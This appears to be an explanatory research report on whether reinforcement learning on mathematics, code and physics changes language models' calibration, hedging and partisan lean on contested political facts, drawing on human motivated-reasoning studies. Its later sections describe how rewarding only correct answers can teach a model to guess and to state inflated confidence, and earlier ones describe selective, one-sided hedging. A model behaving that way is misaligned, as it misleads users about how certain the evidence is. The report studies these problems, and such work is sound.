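# Does training AI models on mathematics, code and physics make them better calibrated on politically contested questions?

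## The question, the terms and the measures

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Since 2024 many developers have added a stage of training that rewards the model for correct answers to checkable problems, mostly in mathematics and code. The best-known results are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These models have improved greatly at mathematics and programming. People also ask them about crime, immigration, wages and the climate, where political camps disagree about the facts, and the training's effect on those answers is much less clear. It could change how well a model's confidence matches the truth, how much the model hedges, or which side its answers favour.

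One such claim is that crime rose in the United States in 2025. Americans' beliefs about crime differ by party. In October 2024 Gallup found that 90% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought crime had gone up over the previous year, the widest gap in its records. By November 2026 the order had reversed. *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (Asher, 2026) reports that 35% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats thought crime had gone up. The party out of the White House has been more likely to think so in all but 5 of the last 32 years of the survey, and Gallup doubts that such swings follow real changes in crime. The FBI published its count for 2025 in August 2026. KSL's *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* reports that homicides fell by 18.1%, violent crime as a whole by 9.3% and property crime by 12.4%.

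A model trained on mathematics should presumably give this claim a very low probability and cite the FBI's figures. Learning algebra does not teach a model those figures, so the training can only help indirectly, perhaps by instilling a habit of checking numbers before answering. It could also do harm indirectly, by teaching the model to always commit to an answer. Doing so loses no marks in a mathematics exercise where a blank earns zero, but it is a bad habit where the evidence is thin.

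### How a model is built

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published every stage of its development. In pretraining, the first stage described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text. A shorter "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens then emphasises mathematics, code and general-knowledge questions. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a dependable assistant.

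Three further stages of training turn it into one. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers, which for a reasoning model include long stretches of working. Preference tuning, here by a method called DPO, trains the model to favour the better of two answers. For Olmo 3's reasoning version, a large model wrote the better answers and a small model wrote the worse ones. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines RLVR by the source of the reward, which is an automatic check instead of a model of human preferences. In this report, "formal-domain training" means RLVR on problems from mathematics, code, physics and similar fields.

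The earlier stages matter because they contain political text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) sampled the training data of the previous Olmo generation and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in pretraining, midtraining, SFT and preference tuning. A political lean in a finished reasoning model may therefore have been present before reinforcement learning on mathematics began.

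*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, an algorithm that many RLVR projects now use. It grades each attempt at a problem against other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 40. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. Three reach the correct answer, 820, and five do not. A checker compares each final number with the reference answer and awards 1 or 0. The group's average is 0.375, so each correct attempt has an "advantage" of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, with a cap on how far one step can go.

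*DeepSeekMath* used a version that sampled 64 attempts per question, took its scores from a second trained model instead of a fixed rule, and divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The standard deviation in the example is 0.484, so dividing by it would turn the advantages into +1.29 and −0.77. Ettinger and colleagues leave out the division because it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

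If all eight attempts fail, the average reward is zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that a model learns only when rewards differ within the group, however many attempts were wrong. Developers choose their problems accordingly. For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues first ran eight trial attempts at each problem and removed the problems that the model got right more than 62.5% of the time, or at least six times out of eight.

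This calculation doesn't include the model's confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a well-founded answer, and that declining to answer is rewarded as little as a mistake. The update also reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including any expressions of certainty.

Even the last stage of a reasoning model's training usually covers more than formal domains. Of the 104,869 problems in the reinforcement learning set for Olmo 3's reasoning version, about half (53,296) are mathematics or code. Another 30,186 test whether the model follows precise instructions, and 21,387 are general chat, which a second language model scores from 0 to 1. One source of the chat problems includes political debates. So if this model handled a question about crime differently after the last stage, mathematics would be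 only one possible cause. Ettinger and colleagues also released small variants trained directly from the base model with RLVR on mathematics alone or code alone, which allow a much cleaner test.

### Calibration and its two common scores

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right: of the claims it holds at 70%, about 70% should be true. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the usual recipe. Sort the answers into equal-width bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

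ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

For example, a model might assign a probability of 90% to each of five claims, four of which are true, and 60% to each of five others, two of which are true. The model is overconfident in both bins, by 0.10 in the first and 0.20 in the second. Each bin has half the claims, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

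The Brier score is older and was proposed for grading weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). In its now common form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for true and 0 for false, averaged over all claims. A claim held at 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. The average for the ten claims above is 0.225.

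It has a useful property, which statisticians call being a proper scoring rule: honesty is the best policy. If a claim has probability *p* of being true and the model states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

and this is lowest when *q* equals *p*. With *p* at 0.7, a stated 70% costs 0.21 on average and a stated 100% costs 0.30.

A model can have a perfect ECE without separating likelier claims from less likely ones. Suppose a second model puts all ten claims at 60%. Six of the ten are true, so its ECE is zero, but its Brier score is worse than the first model's (0.24 against 0.225). *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) reports this effect in practice. In that study, language models rated texts for qualities such as politeness, with human ratings as the truth, and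 standard statistical corrections were then applied to the models' confidence. For one small model, a correction cut ECE from 0.441 to 0.033 but only about halved the Brier score, from 0.420 to 0.215. Across models, such corrections tended to move the confidence values into a narrow band near the average success rate. A study that reports only ECE can't rule out that a model's low score came about in this way.

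Results also depend on where the confidence figure comes from, so two studies of "calibration" may be measuring rather different things. A researcher can ask the model for a percentage, compute one from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or repeat the question and count how often the answers agree. For the same small model, Wang and colleagues got an error of 0.459 from stated percentages and 0.180 from word probabilities.

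### Which disputed claims can have a score

Calibration can only be measured on questions that have a true answer, and many political disagreements have none. The Marshall Project (2025) reported a poll in which around 80% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats favoured sending the National Guard into American cities to fight crime. Whether a president ought to do that is a value question, which crime statistics cannot settle because the answer depends on how one weighs safety against the use of soldiers at home. The claim about crime in 2025 is a contested empirical claim, meaning that the two sides hold different beliefs about it but evidence can settle it. Political disputes often involve both values and empirical claims. Whether Guard deployments reduce crime is an empirical question within the policy dispute, and a model could answer it correctly or incorrectly without taking a position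 on the policy.

Official statistics are the simplest answer key, provided the claim is exact enough. Asher notes that Gallup's question leaves "crime" undefined, so one respondent may be thinking of car break-ins and another of murder. This makes little difference for 2025, because every major category fell, as did crime that victims never reported to the police. In a year when murder fell and car theft rose, "crime rose" could not be scored until someone specified the offence. The period also matters, because respondents to a poll in November 2026 are asked about twelve months that the FBI has not yet fully counted. A calibrated model should be a little less sure about those months than about 2025.

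Forecasts provide a second answer key. Whether unemployment will pass 5% by a given date is uncertain today but known afterwards, and a model cannot have memorised the answer to a question about the future. The third is strong expert consensus, such as that on the human contribution to recent global warming. It works less well as consensus weakens. Economists disagree about the job losses from a moderate rise in the minimum wage, for example, so marking a model right or wrong would mean siding with one group of them. The sensible course in such cases is to leave the claim out, or to compare the model's confidence with the spread of expert opinion and call the result something other than calibration.

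Leaving out claims that can't be scored is normal practice. In one test in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), which concerned biographies rather than politics, 12 of 100 claims had too little evidence either way, so the calibration figures cover the other 88. The same study shows how much a faulty answer key can distort results. Its automatic scoring had marked some correct answers wrong over trivial differences in a name, and one reference answer was mistaken. Correcting these errors raised measured accuracy by four points for one model and three for another. It also substantially improved measured calibration, because a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Such errors are probably more or less random in biographies, but they may not be in politics. If the people who write the key share a political outlook, their mistakes could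 mostly affect claims from one side and make the model appear politically biased.

### Calibration, hedging and lean are separate outcomes

Hedging means qualifying an answer with caveats, opposing views or statements of uncertainty. A model can be well calibrated and still hedge in a misleading way. For example, it might assign a 97% probability to the statement that crime fell in 2025 but write three sentences on how views differ, leaving the reader with the impression that the question is open. Selective hedging is harder to spot. A model favours one party, without asserting anything false, when it adds caveats to facts that are awkward for that party but plainly states facts that are awkward for the other. Abstention means declining to answer, which usually removes the claim from the calibration score.

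Partisan lean is a systematic tendency of answers to favour one political side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) objects to talk of "political bias" on the ground that bias means deviation from neutrality, and political neutrality has no agreed definition. The objection seems right for value questions, and it applies to most of the political tests that researchers have given to models. It applies less to contested empirical claims, because researchers can compare a model's answers with the truth and check whether its errors favour one side.

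Someone still has to decide which side a claim favors. *IssueBench* (2025), which tests the views models express when helping people write about political issues, matched policy positions to parties using an opinion site's data on where Republican and Democratic voters stand. By that measure, every model tested leaned Democratic on the 20 issues with usable data. Survey data can be used to match factual claims to parties too, but the labels need dates because partisan beliefs change. In 2024, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe that crime was rising, but by late 2026 Democrats were slightly more likely to believe it.

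A model can have a perfect overall calibration score and still favor one political side. Suppose it assigns a probability of 70% to each of twenty claims, ten that favor the left and ten that favor the right. Six of the left-favoring claims and eight of the right-favoring ones are true. That makes fourteen of the twenty true, or exactly 70%, so the ECE is zero. Yet the model overestimates the left-favoring claims by ten percentage points and underestimates the right-favoring ones by ten. The Brier score barely reflects this bias either. It is 0.21, and would improve only to 0.20 if the model assigned 60% to the left-favoring claims and 80% to the right-favoring ones.

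The remedy is to compute the gap between confidence and the share of claims that are true separately for each side, keeping its plus or minus sign. This requires a fair number of claims. With ten claims per side, a difference between six true and eight true could easily be chance, and a ten-point gap on one side reaches two standard errors only with about 84 claims on that side.

The test also needs true and false claims from both sides. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of questions about German politics, found that a GPT model rejected false claims associated with the far-right party AfD more readily than those associated with other parties, even where its knowledge of the subject was weak. A test made up only of false claims would count these rejections as accuracy. But if they do not depend on what the model knows, the model may also reject true claims associated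 with the same party. The study tested a finished product, so it does not show which training stage was responsible.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The most direct way to learn what a stage of training does is to test the same model before and after it. If the prompts and settings stay fixed, any difference in the answers comes from the training. Tu and colleagues argue that many published comparisons fail this condition, for instance because the trained model got more attempts per question or stopped declining the hard ones. One of their tables, on factual questions with no political slant, shows how comparing against the wrong earlier model can mislead. The chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model, left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a related model with reinforcement learning left 103. A third related model, which had only SFT on another model's reasoning, left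 102, so the first two figures do not establish that reinforcement learning caused the drop. Calibration comparisons can also mislead, because a model that answers everything faces harder questions than one that skips the doubtful ones. Tu and colleagues therefore compute ECE only on questions that both models attempted.

Some models let the user switch written reasoning, or thinking, on or off, which makes a second comparison possible. Both modes use the same trained weights, so any difference reflects the time spent thinking before answering. Ettinger and colleagues report that Qwen 3 32B scores 70.9% with thinking and 21.3% without on a 2025 competition mathematics test. The gap is much smaller on short factual questions, where it scores 30.7% with thinking and 25.9% without. Neither gap measures the effect of RLVR, because the model has had the same training in both modes. That training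 might have changed the model's answers about crime even if they were identical in both modes.

The third comparison is between two different products, such as a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model. It is the easiest to run but the hardest to interpret, because even models from the same family can differ in many ways. Olmo 3's reasoning and chat versions, for example, share a base model but were trained on different supervised fine-tuning examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning problems. Models from different companies usually also differ in their pretraining data and their developers' rules for political topics. This comparison can establish which product currently gives better-calibrated or less slanted answers, which is what a user needs to know. Attributing the difference to mathematics training requires before-and-after evidence.

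## Arguments and human evidence on whether better reasoning reduces partisan error

Psychologists were testing whether good reasoners are less partisan about facts well before reasoning models existed. Most of their experiments compare people who already differ in skill, and only a few test an intervention, so they can't show what training on mathematics, code and physics does to a model. But the arguments are much the same for people and models, and the human evidence has considerably weakened one of them.

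### Why formal training might reduce partisan error

Some partisan errors are mistakes of inference. Suppose crime rose in 223 cities that had banned the carrying of concealed handguns and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and in 84% of those without one, so the figures favour the ban. A reader who dislikes gun control could easily look only at the cities with a ban and conclude that it backfired. Someone who routinely compares rates will notice the mistake whatever their politics.

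Formal-domain training rewards that sort of routine. If this table were a mathematics exercise, only attempts that worked out both rates would earn the reward. Over thousands of problems, the model might also learn more general habits, such as rechecking a calculation or dropping an answer that doesn't fit the data. If it keeps those habits when a user asks about gun control, it should make fewer mistakes of this type, including some partisan ones.

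Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, call the human version of this argument the science comprehension thesis. On this view, people fight over climate change or nuclear waste because they understand scientific evidence poorly and rely on quick, intuitive judgment (which psychologists often call System 1), which gives too much weight to vivid cases. More skill and slower, deliberate thinking (System 2) should then bring the two sides closer to the evidence and so to each other.

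For a model, the argument depends on habits learned in mathematics spreading to other subjects. Checking is unusually easy in mathematics. A solver can substitute an answer back into the equation, but there is no equivalent check for the claim that a moderate rise in the minimum wage destroys jobs. A model could learn to check its work thoroughly and still have nothing to check most political answers against.

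### Why it might not

RLVR acts on behaviour that changes the reward. A model might read crime statistics more sceptically when they reflect badly on one party, but this doesn't affect its score on an algebra problem, so the updates don't directly discourage it. They might weaken the habit by accident, through some broader change in how the model handles evidence, but they might also strengthen it.

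A more worrying possibility is that reasoning skill makes bias worse. Kahan and colleagues call their version of this idea the identity-protective cognition thesis. An ordinary person's opinion about global warming has no noticeable effect on the climate, but someone who voices the wrong opinion among friends can lose trust, standing and perhaps a job. It can therefore make sense for people to engage in motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion they already favour. Anyone can find out what their own side believes, but a skilled reasoner can also find evidence for it and spot the flaws in a study that contradicts it.

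There is a further objection that applies even to a reasoner who cares only about the truth. Reasoning has to start from existing beliefs, and two people can start from different ones. Bayes' rule describes how a flawless reasoner revises a belief when new evidence arrives:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose Ana gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1, and Ben gives it 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Both read a study with a likelihood ratio of 3, which triples their odds. Ana's odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%, and Ben's rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Both have updated correctly, but they still disagree about whether the claim is probably true.

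Three more independent studies of the same strength would bring Ana and Ben closer together, at 99.7% and 95%. But many contested claims don't have four good studies that all point the same way. In the meantime, Ana and Ben can't both be well calibrated on claims like this one, and they can't work out who is right just by updating well.

Now suppose Ana and Ben also differ in how far they trust the study's source. If the source is sound, it reports a positive result with probability 75% when the claim is true and 25% when it is false, which gives the likelihood ratio of 3. If the source is unsound, it reports a positive result half the time whether or not the claim is true. Ana is 90% confident that the source is sound. For her, the chance of a positive report is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.725 if the claim is true and 0.275 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.6. Ben gives the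 source only a 20% chance of being sound, so his ratio is about 1.2. Ana ends at 91% and Ben at 23%. Reading the study has widened the gap between them from 60 points to 68, and again neither has made a mistake.

Ana and Ben can come to trust a source differently even if they start with the same view of it. Suppose both give it a 50% chance of being sound. The positive report is roughly what Ana expected from a sound source, so her trust rises to 57%. The report surprises Ben, so his trust falls to 41%. The source's next report will therefore count for more with Ana than with Ben.

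Motivated reasoning can look just like Ben's reasoning to an observer. A motivated person distrusts the source because the conclusion is unwelcome, whereas Ben distrusts it because the conclusion is improbable given what he knew. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, quote Kahan on why observers confuse the two. A motivated person's judgment of new evidence seems to follow from her earlier beliefs, but her political identity has shaped both.

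An experiment by Thaler (2024), described in Qiao (2026), *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, gets around the problem. Participants answered politically loaded factual questions, then each received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants didn't know which. If they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below their guess, they should have expected both sources to be equally likely to send either message, so the message should not have changed their trust in the source. But participants put too much trust in messages that favoured their own party.

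A language model's starting beliefs come largely from its pretraining text, and its trust in particular newspapers, agencies and journals presumably does too. Mathematics problems contain no evidence about whether the FBI's figures are more reliable than a campaign's press release. If formal-domain training improved only the updating step, a model that started in Ben's position would update more competently, but from the same beliefs and with the same trust in sources.

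Better technique might still help with one part of the problem, choosing between rival explanations of the same evidence. Qiao tested this in a laboratory with carts, urns and coloured balls. A computer picked one of two carts, picked Urn X or Urn Y from it, and drew a ball. Participants saw the ball's colour and stated the probability that it came from an Urn X. In an example with numbers chosen only for illustration, eight of ten balls are purple in Cart A's Urn X and four of ten in its Urn Y, while Cart B's urns have three and seven. The two carts and the two urns are equally likely, and the ball is purple. The correct answer, which averages over both carts, is 50%. Purple is slightly more common in Cart A, and someone who therefore assumes the ball came from there will say 67%. If that person is nudged into assuming Cart B instead, the answer drops to 30%. Relying on one explanation gives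 people more room to reach the answer they want.

Qiao's results fit this account. More than 60% of the participants averaged over the carts, around 17% went with the cart that fitted best, and the rest hardly revised their beliefs. In some rounds participants earned more if the urn was X, which gave them a reason to hope for X but no evidence for it. This bonus raised the stated probability of X by 8.4 percentage points among those who picked the best-fitting cart and by 0.5 among those who averaged. But this compares types of people. Qiao didn't teach anyone to average, and the stakes were money, not politics. It also isn't obvious that mathematics would teach a model to keep considering several explanations. A reward for one correct final answer could just as easily favour committing to the explanation that fits best.

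### The gun-ban experiment

Kahan and colleagues tested the science comprehension theory against the identity-protection theory in a 2013 experiment with 1,111 American adults. They first measured numeracy, meaning both mathematical ability and a disposition to use it. Their test included questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every problem has an obvious but wrong answer, so a good score depends partly on stopping to check.

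Each participant then interpreted one table of the kind described above. For some, it showed how many people's rashes got better or worse in a trial of a new skin cream. For others, it gave the number of cities with and without a ban on concealed handguns. The researchers kept the numbers the same and swapped the column headings, so that some participants saw figures showing that the ban reduced crime and others saw the opposite. They chose the numbers so that reading only the first row or only the first column, the two usual shortcuts, would give the wrong answer.

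59% of participants got the task wrong. Numeracy helped a great deal with the skin-cream tables, which 75% of the most numerate tenth interpreted correctly. Only 57% of the most numerate tenth interpreted the gun-ban tables correctly, and numeracy helped there mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's politics. Kahan and colleagues estimate that, among people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly, those whose side the gun-ban figures supported were 45 percentage points more likely to get the task right than those whose side the figures contradicted. The gap was 25 points among people who had answered three correctly. The skin-cream tables produced no meaningful gap between the parties at either level of numeracy.

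Kahan and colleagues attribute this to selective effort. The shortcut quickly gives everyone an answer. Numerate people accept it when it is welcome, as anyone else would, but when it is unwelcome they do the full calculation, which less numerate people can't do, and find a reason to reject it. A model could conceivably do the same by checking results more carefully when they point to an answer that its earlier training disfavoured.

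The finding became famous, but its central estimate is imprecise. The difference between the two gaps is 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the data are compatible with anything from a small effect (4 points) to a very large one (36 points). Kahan and colleagues also cite surveys in which the people who understand science best are the most divided over climate change and nuclear power. Such surveys can't separate the effect of skill from the effects of whatever goes with it, including what skilled people read and whom they know. Kahan and colleagues stress that the problem is rare. Americans of all parties agree that antibiotics work against bacteria, and most factual questions never become signs of political loyalty.

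Work by Keith Stanovich and his colleagues supports a more modest version of the pessimistic view. *Interpreting politically charged numerical information* (2020) cites their finding that American college entrance exam scores, which correlate with numeracy and intelligence, are unrelated to many cognitive biases. This suggests that high ability often doesn't protect people from bias, though it doesn't make them more biased either.

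### What happened when others repeated it

Several teams looked for the motivated numeracy effect and didn't find it. In emails reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that one of these studies shouldn't be called a failed replication, because its sample differed from his in size and in its spread of numeracy and ideology. One of its authors largely accepted this. The objection was reasonable at the time, because detecting that a gap between two groups grows with numeracy takes far more data than detecting the gap itself, and a small sample of similar people could easily miss that growth.

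Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication with 3,000 participants, one of several larger studies that followed. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, report that the replication found no general tendency for the effect of ideology to depend on numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, classify its results as mixed. They also list two other mixed results, six failures to replicate and one independent success, in Australia.

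Stagnaro and colleagues' own study is the best test so far. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as Kahan and colleagues had, from a panel that samples the American population at random. One of the original authors had confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each participant saw a table with the same numbers as in the original study, on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

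People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better, and numeracy helped them almost equally with welcome and unwelcome answers. On gun control, the original study's topic, participants below the median in numeracy did 19 points better when the answer suited them, while those above it did only 2 points better. This is the opposite of the original pattern, in which the gap was larger among more numerate people. The results on taxes leaned in the original direction, but neither contrast was statistically significant, so both are weak evidence.

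These results are strong evidence against the idea that skill with numbers amplifies partisan bias, but they offer little support for the idea that it removes that bias. Across the five topics, numerate people made fewer mistakes both when the correct answer was politically welcome to them and when it was unwelcome, and the gap in accuracy between the two stayed about the same size. If a model behaved like these participants, mathematics training would make it more accurate on political data but no more even-handed.

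*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* makes a similar distinction, though its evidence is weaker. Participants judged two fictitious studies, and the paper reports that more numerate people treated the studies more equally overall. It remained unclear whether numeracy also reduced people's bias towards their own climate attitudes, because the data couldn't distinguish a small effect from none.

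*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports two British experiments that replaced the gun ban with a question about whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for Islamic extremism. They too found no sign that numeracy increased the ideological gap. But in the second experiment, highly numerate participants got 85% of the skin-cream answers right and only 75% of the prayer-room answers, whereas the least numerate did about equally badly on both. The first experiment showed the same pattern. A charged topic apparently stops some capable people from using their skill, whichever answer they would prefer. If a model behaved the same way, strong scores on neutral data would overstate how well it reads political data.

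### Party loyalty or prior belief

Party only roughly predicts what someone believes about a particular topic, and some of the bias in these experiments may come from the belief itself. Just before the 2020 election, Maguire and colleagues gave 1,500 Americans tables about COVID-19, on topics including face masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted. Democrats and Republicans read the tables almost identically, regardless of numeracy. Participants of both parties tended to see what they already expected. One table, meant to be neutral, compared how common a dry cough was with COVID-19 and with influenza, and had two versions showing opposite results. Averaged over both versions, 86% of participants concluded that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19.

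Maguire and colleagues also cite earlier work by Pennycook and others linking scepticism about COVID-19 to people's choice of news outlets. If news choice is the main source of the partisan divide, the two sides differ mostly in what they have heard, and better reasoning about a given table would do little to reduce their disagreement.

Yu and Opfer found something closer to the original effect when they looked at people's prior beliefs instead of their party. They gave the skin-cream and gun-ban tables to 1,000 people recruited online and found no motivated numeracy in their planned analysis. In an unplanned analysis, which used what each person had said beforehand about the cream or the ban, numeracy helped people more when the figures agreed with their expectation than when they didn't. This was true for both the cream and the ban. On this account, more numerate people defend what they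 already believe, whether or not the belief is political.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Participants got 49.9% of the answers right on a question with two options, about what guessing would produce. The researchers registered their plan after analysing data from the first 429 people. Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a larger and better sample and found that numeracy made no significant difference to the influence of prior beliefs.

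Gustafsson and colleagues argue convincingly that relying on prior beliefs was an error in the table experiments, because participants had to say what the numbers in a table showed, and a prior belief about the world is irrelevant to that. In the Bayesian example, Ana and Ben may reasonably end up at 92% and 43% on whether gun bans reduce crime, but they should still agree about which of two percentages is higher. The table experiments therefore detect errors of reasoning, but they don't measure the political disagreement that could remain between people who reason flawlessly.

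### Attempts to improve people's answers

Comparisons between more and less numerate people are weak evidence of what would happen if someone became more numerate, because numerate people also tend to differ in schooling, work and reading. Experimental interventions are more relevant to the question about training, but there are fewer of them.

Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021), in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, trained people in approximate arithmetic. The training improved their numeracy and made their judgments of risk more consistent, which is direct evidence that practice in a formal skill can carry over to a different kind of judgment. But the judgments weren't political, and greater consistency doesn't establish greater accuracy, since a person can consistently overrate a danger.

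In the other experiments, people got help with the specific problem they were solving. *Interpreting politically charged numerical information* reports a study in which some participants got tables with easier numbers, such as 20 against 10 in one row and 15 against 15 in the other. These participants solved more of the problems, but Gustafsson and colleagues note in their review of the study that the answers still leaned towards participants' beliefs nearly as much as with harder numbers.

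Gustafsson and colleagues then tried two other kinds of help. Participants answered once unaided and then saw the same table again with help. In the first experiment (974 people), the help was a paragraph that explained the calculation and worked out the percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the ideological bias shrank only slightly. In the second experiment (1,004 people), the percentages were printed in the table. Accuracy rose from 51% to 72%, and most of the bias disappeared.

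The change was largest among people who scored high on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures attachment to authority and tradition. When the figures showed that generous rules had increased support for extremism, the share of them who answered correctly was 64% both before and after the percentages appeared. When the figures showed a decrease, the share rose from 31% to 62%. Among people at the low end of the scale, the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers narrowed from 19 points to 13. These comparisons include only 171 people, all at the two extremes of the scale, who saw the prayer-room table, and no group tried the table twice without help. Still, practice alone probably doesn't explain the change, because participants in the first experiment also had a second attempt and remained biased.

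Both experiments gave people the same percentages, so their results seem to differ because extracting the percentages from a paragraph takes effort. Gustafsson and colleagues draw on work by Pennycook and Rand, who argue that people with the tools to analyse information often don't bother to use them. Participants in a paid online study aren't penalised for a wrong answer, and they can finish quickly by relying on what they already believe. If this is right, a good deal of what looks like motivated reasoning is people not doing the calculation.

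Yu and Opfer got a smaller benefit from drawing the counts as coloured lines of equal length, which made the proportions visible. Accuracy was 56% with the lines and 43% with the table. The lines helped about as much with the skin cream as with the gun ban, so the improvement was not specific to political error. People who saw the lines first also did better on the table afterwards, at 50%, and Yu and Opfer suggest that some of the skill carried over. A simpler explanation is that participants repeated their first answer, since both versions showed the same data. People who saw the table first did slightly worse on the lines, as one would expect if they were repeating their answers.

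### From people to language models

The evidence on effort is the most hopeful for models. Dividing 223 by 298 is a nuisance for someone answering a survey, but a reasoning model can do it in a line or two. A model that routinely does such calculations is in roughly the same position as the participants who saw the percentages in the table, and most of their bias went away. If much of human partisan error comes from skipping the calculation, formal-domain training could remove that kind of error in a model. This assumes that the model had the problem to begin with, which the human studies can't establish.

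The social motive applies less well to models, because a model can't lose friends by reading a table correctly. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) reran four other studies of political motivation on models and found that they didn't respond as people had. Training could still produce a similar bias. If the answers favoured in preference tuning have a political slant, the model will learn that slant, though from a reward rather than a wish to belong. Later training on mathematics wouldn't directly penalise the slant.

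The table task is a poor guide to most political questions. It has a single correct answer that can be checked automatically, so it could appear unchanged in a set of RLVR problems, and a model trained on mathematics may well solve it as it would any other exercise on proportions. Users more often ask whether gun bans reduce crime, without supplying a table. To answer that, the model has to recall studies, decide which ones to believe and judge how far they apply. It then faces the same difficulties as Ana and Ben, because the Bayesian argument does not depend on the reasoner being human.

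Researchers can borrow the method of swapping the headings to test models. In the human experiments, bias appears as a difference between Democrats and Republicans reading the same figures. A model has no counterpart in the opposite party, but a researcher can give it the same numbers under both sets of headings, many times over, and compare the error rates. If it is right 90% of the time when the figures show the ban reducing crime and 80% of the time when they show the ban increasing it, a simple reading is that the model leans towards gun control by ten points. Testing the model before and after RLVR would show whether the training changed the lean or only the overall error rate, which is a cleaner comparison than any between more and less numerate people. The skin-cream table should go through the same procedure, because people have expectations about skin creams too, and a model may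 simply be better at recognising a decrease than an increase.

The error rates would still not measure calibration. These experiments mainly record whether people choose the right one of two answers, and a person can read the table correctly while being far too sure of what it implies about the world. A single fictitious study that found a 9-point difference between two groups of cities, without random assignment, should change a careful reader's opinion of gun bans only a little. A model would pass the test that Kahan and colleagues set by computing both percentages correctly, even if its answer then treated the effect of gun bans as settled, which would be badly overconfident.

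## How rewarding correct answers changes a model's stated confidence

Ordinary RLVR ignores a model's stated confidence, so it does not penalize a model that reads the gun-ban table correctly and then treats the effect of gun bans as settled. In one experiment, the model's confidence rose to near-certainty, and in two others, calibration got worse on subjects outside the training. Other researchers report that reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary ones. Both sets of results are probably right, because the researchers compared different things.

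### What the reward ignores

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. Its expected reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 if it guesses and 0 if it declines to answer. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward whenever there is any chance of being right, which may affect how often models decline to answer. If the model also states its confidence, the expected reward from guessing is still 0.3 whether it states 5%, 30% or 100%, so it has no incentive either to report its chances honestly or to exaggerate them.

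The model can still learn to exaggerate its confidence as a by-product, because GRPO reinforces every token of a successful attempt, including the stated confidence. Take the eight attempts at a sum from the first section, of which three were right (advantage +0.625 each) and five were wrong (−0.375 each). Suppose the model claimed to be 95% sure in two of the right attempts and two of the wrong ones, and 60% sure in the other four. The 95% figure is far too high, since only half of those attempts were right. But its advantages add up to 2 × 0.625 − 2 × 0.375 = +0.5, while those of the 60% figure add up to 0.625 − 3 × 0.375 = −0.5, so the update makes the model more likely to claim 95% next time.

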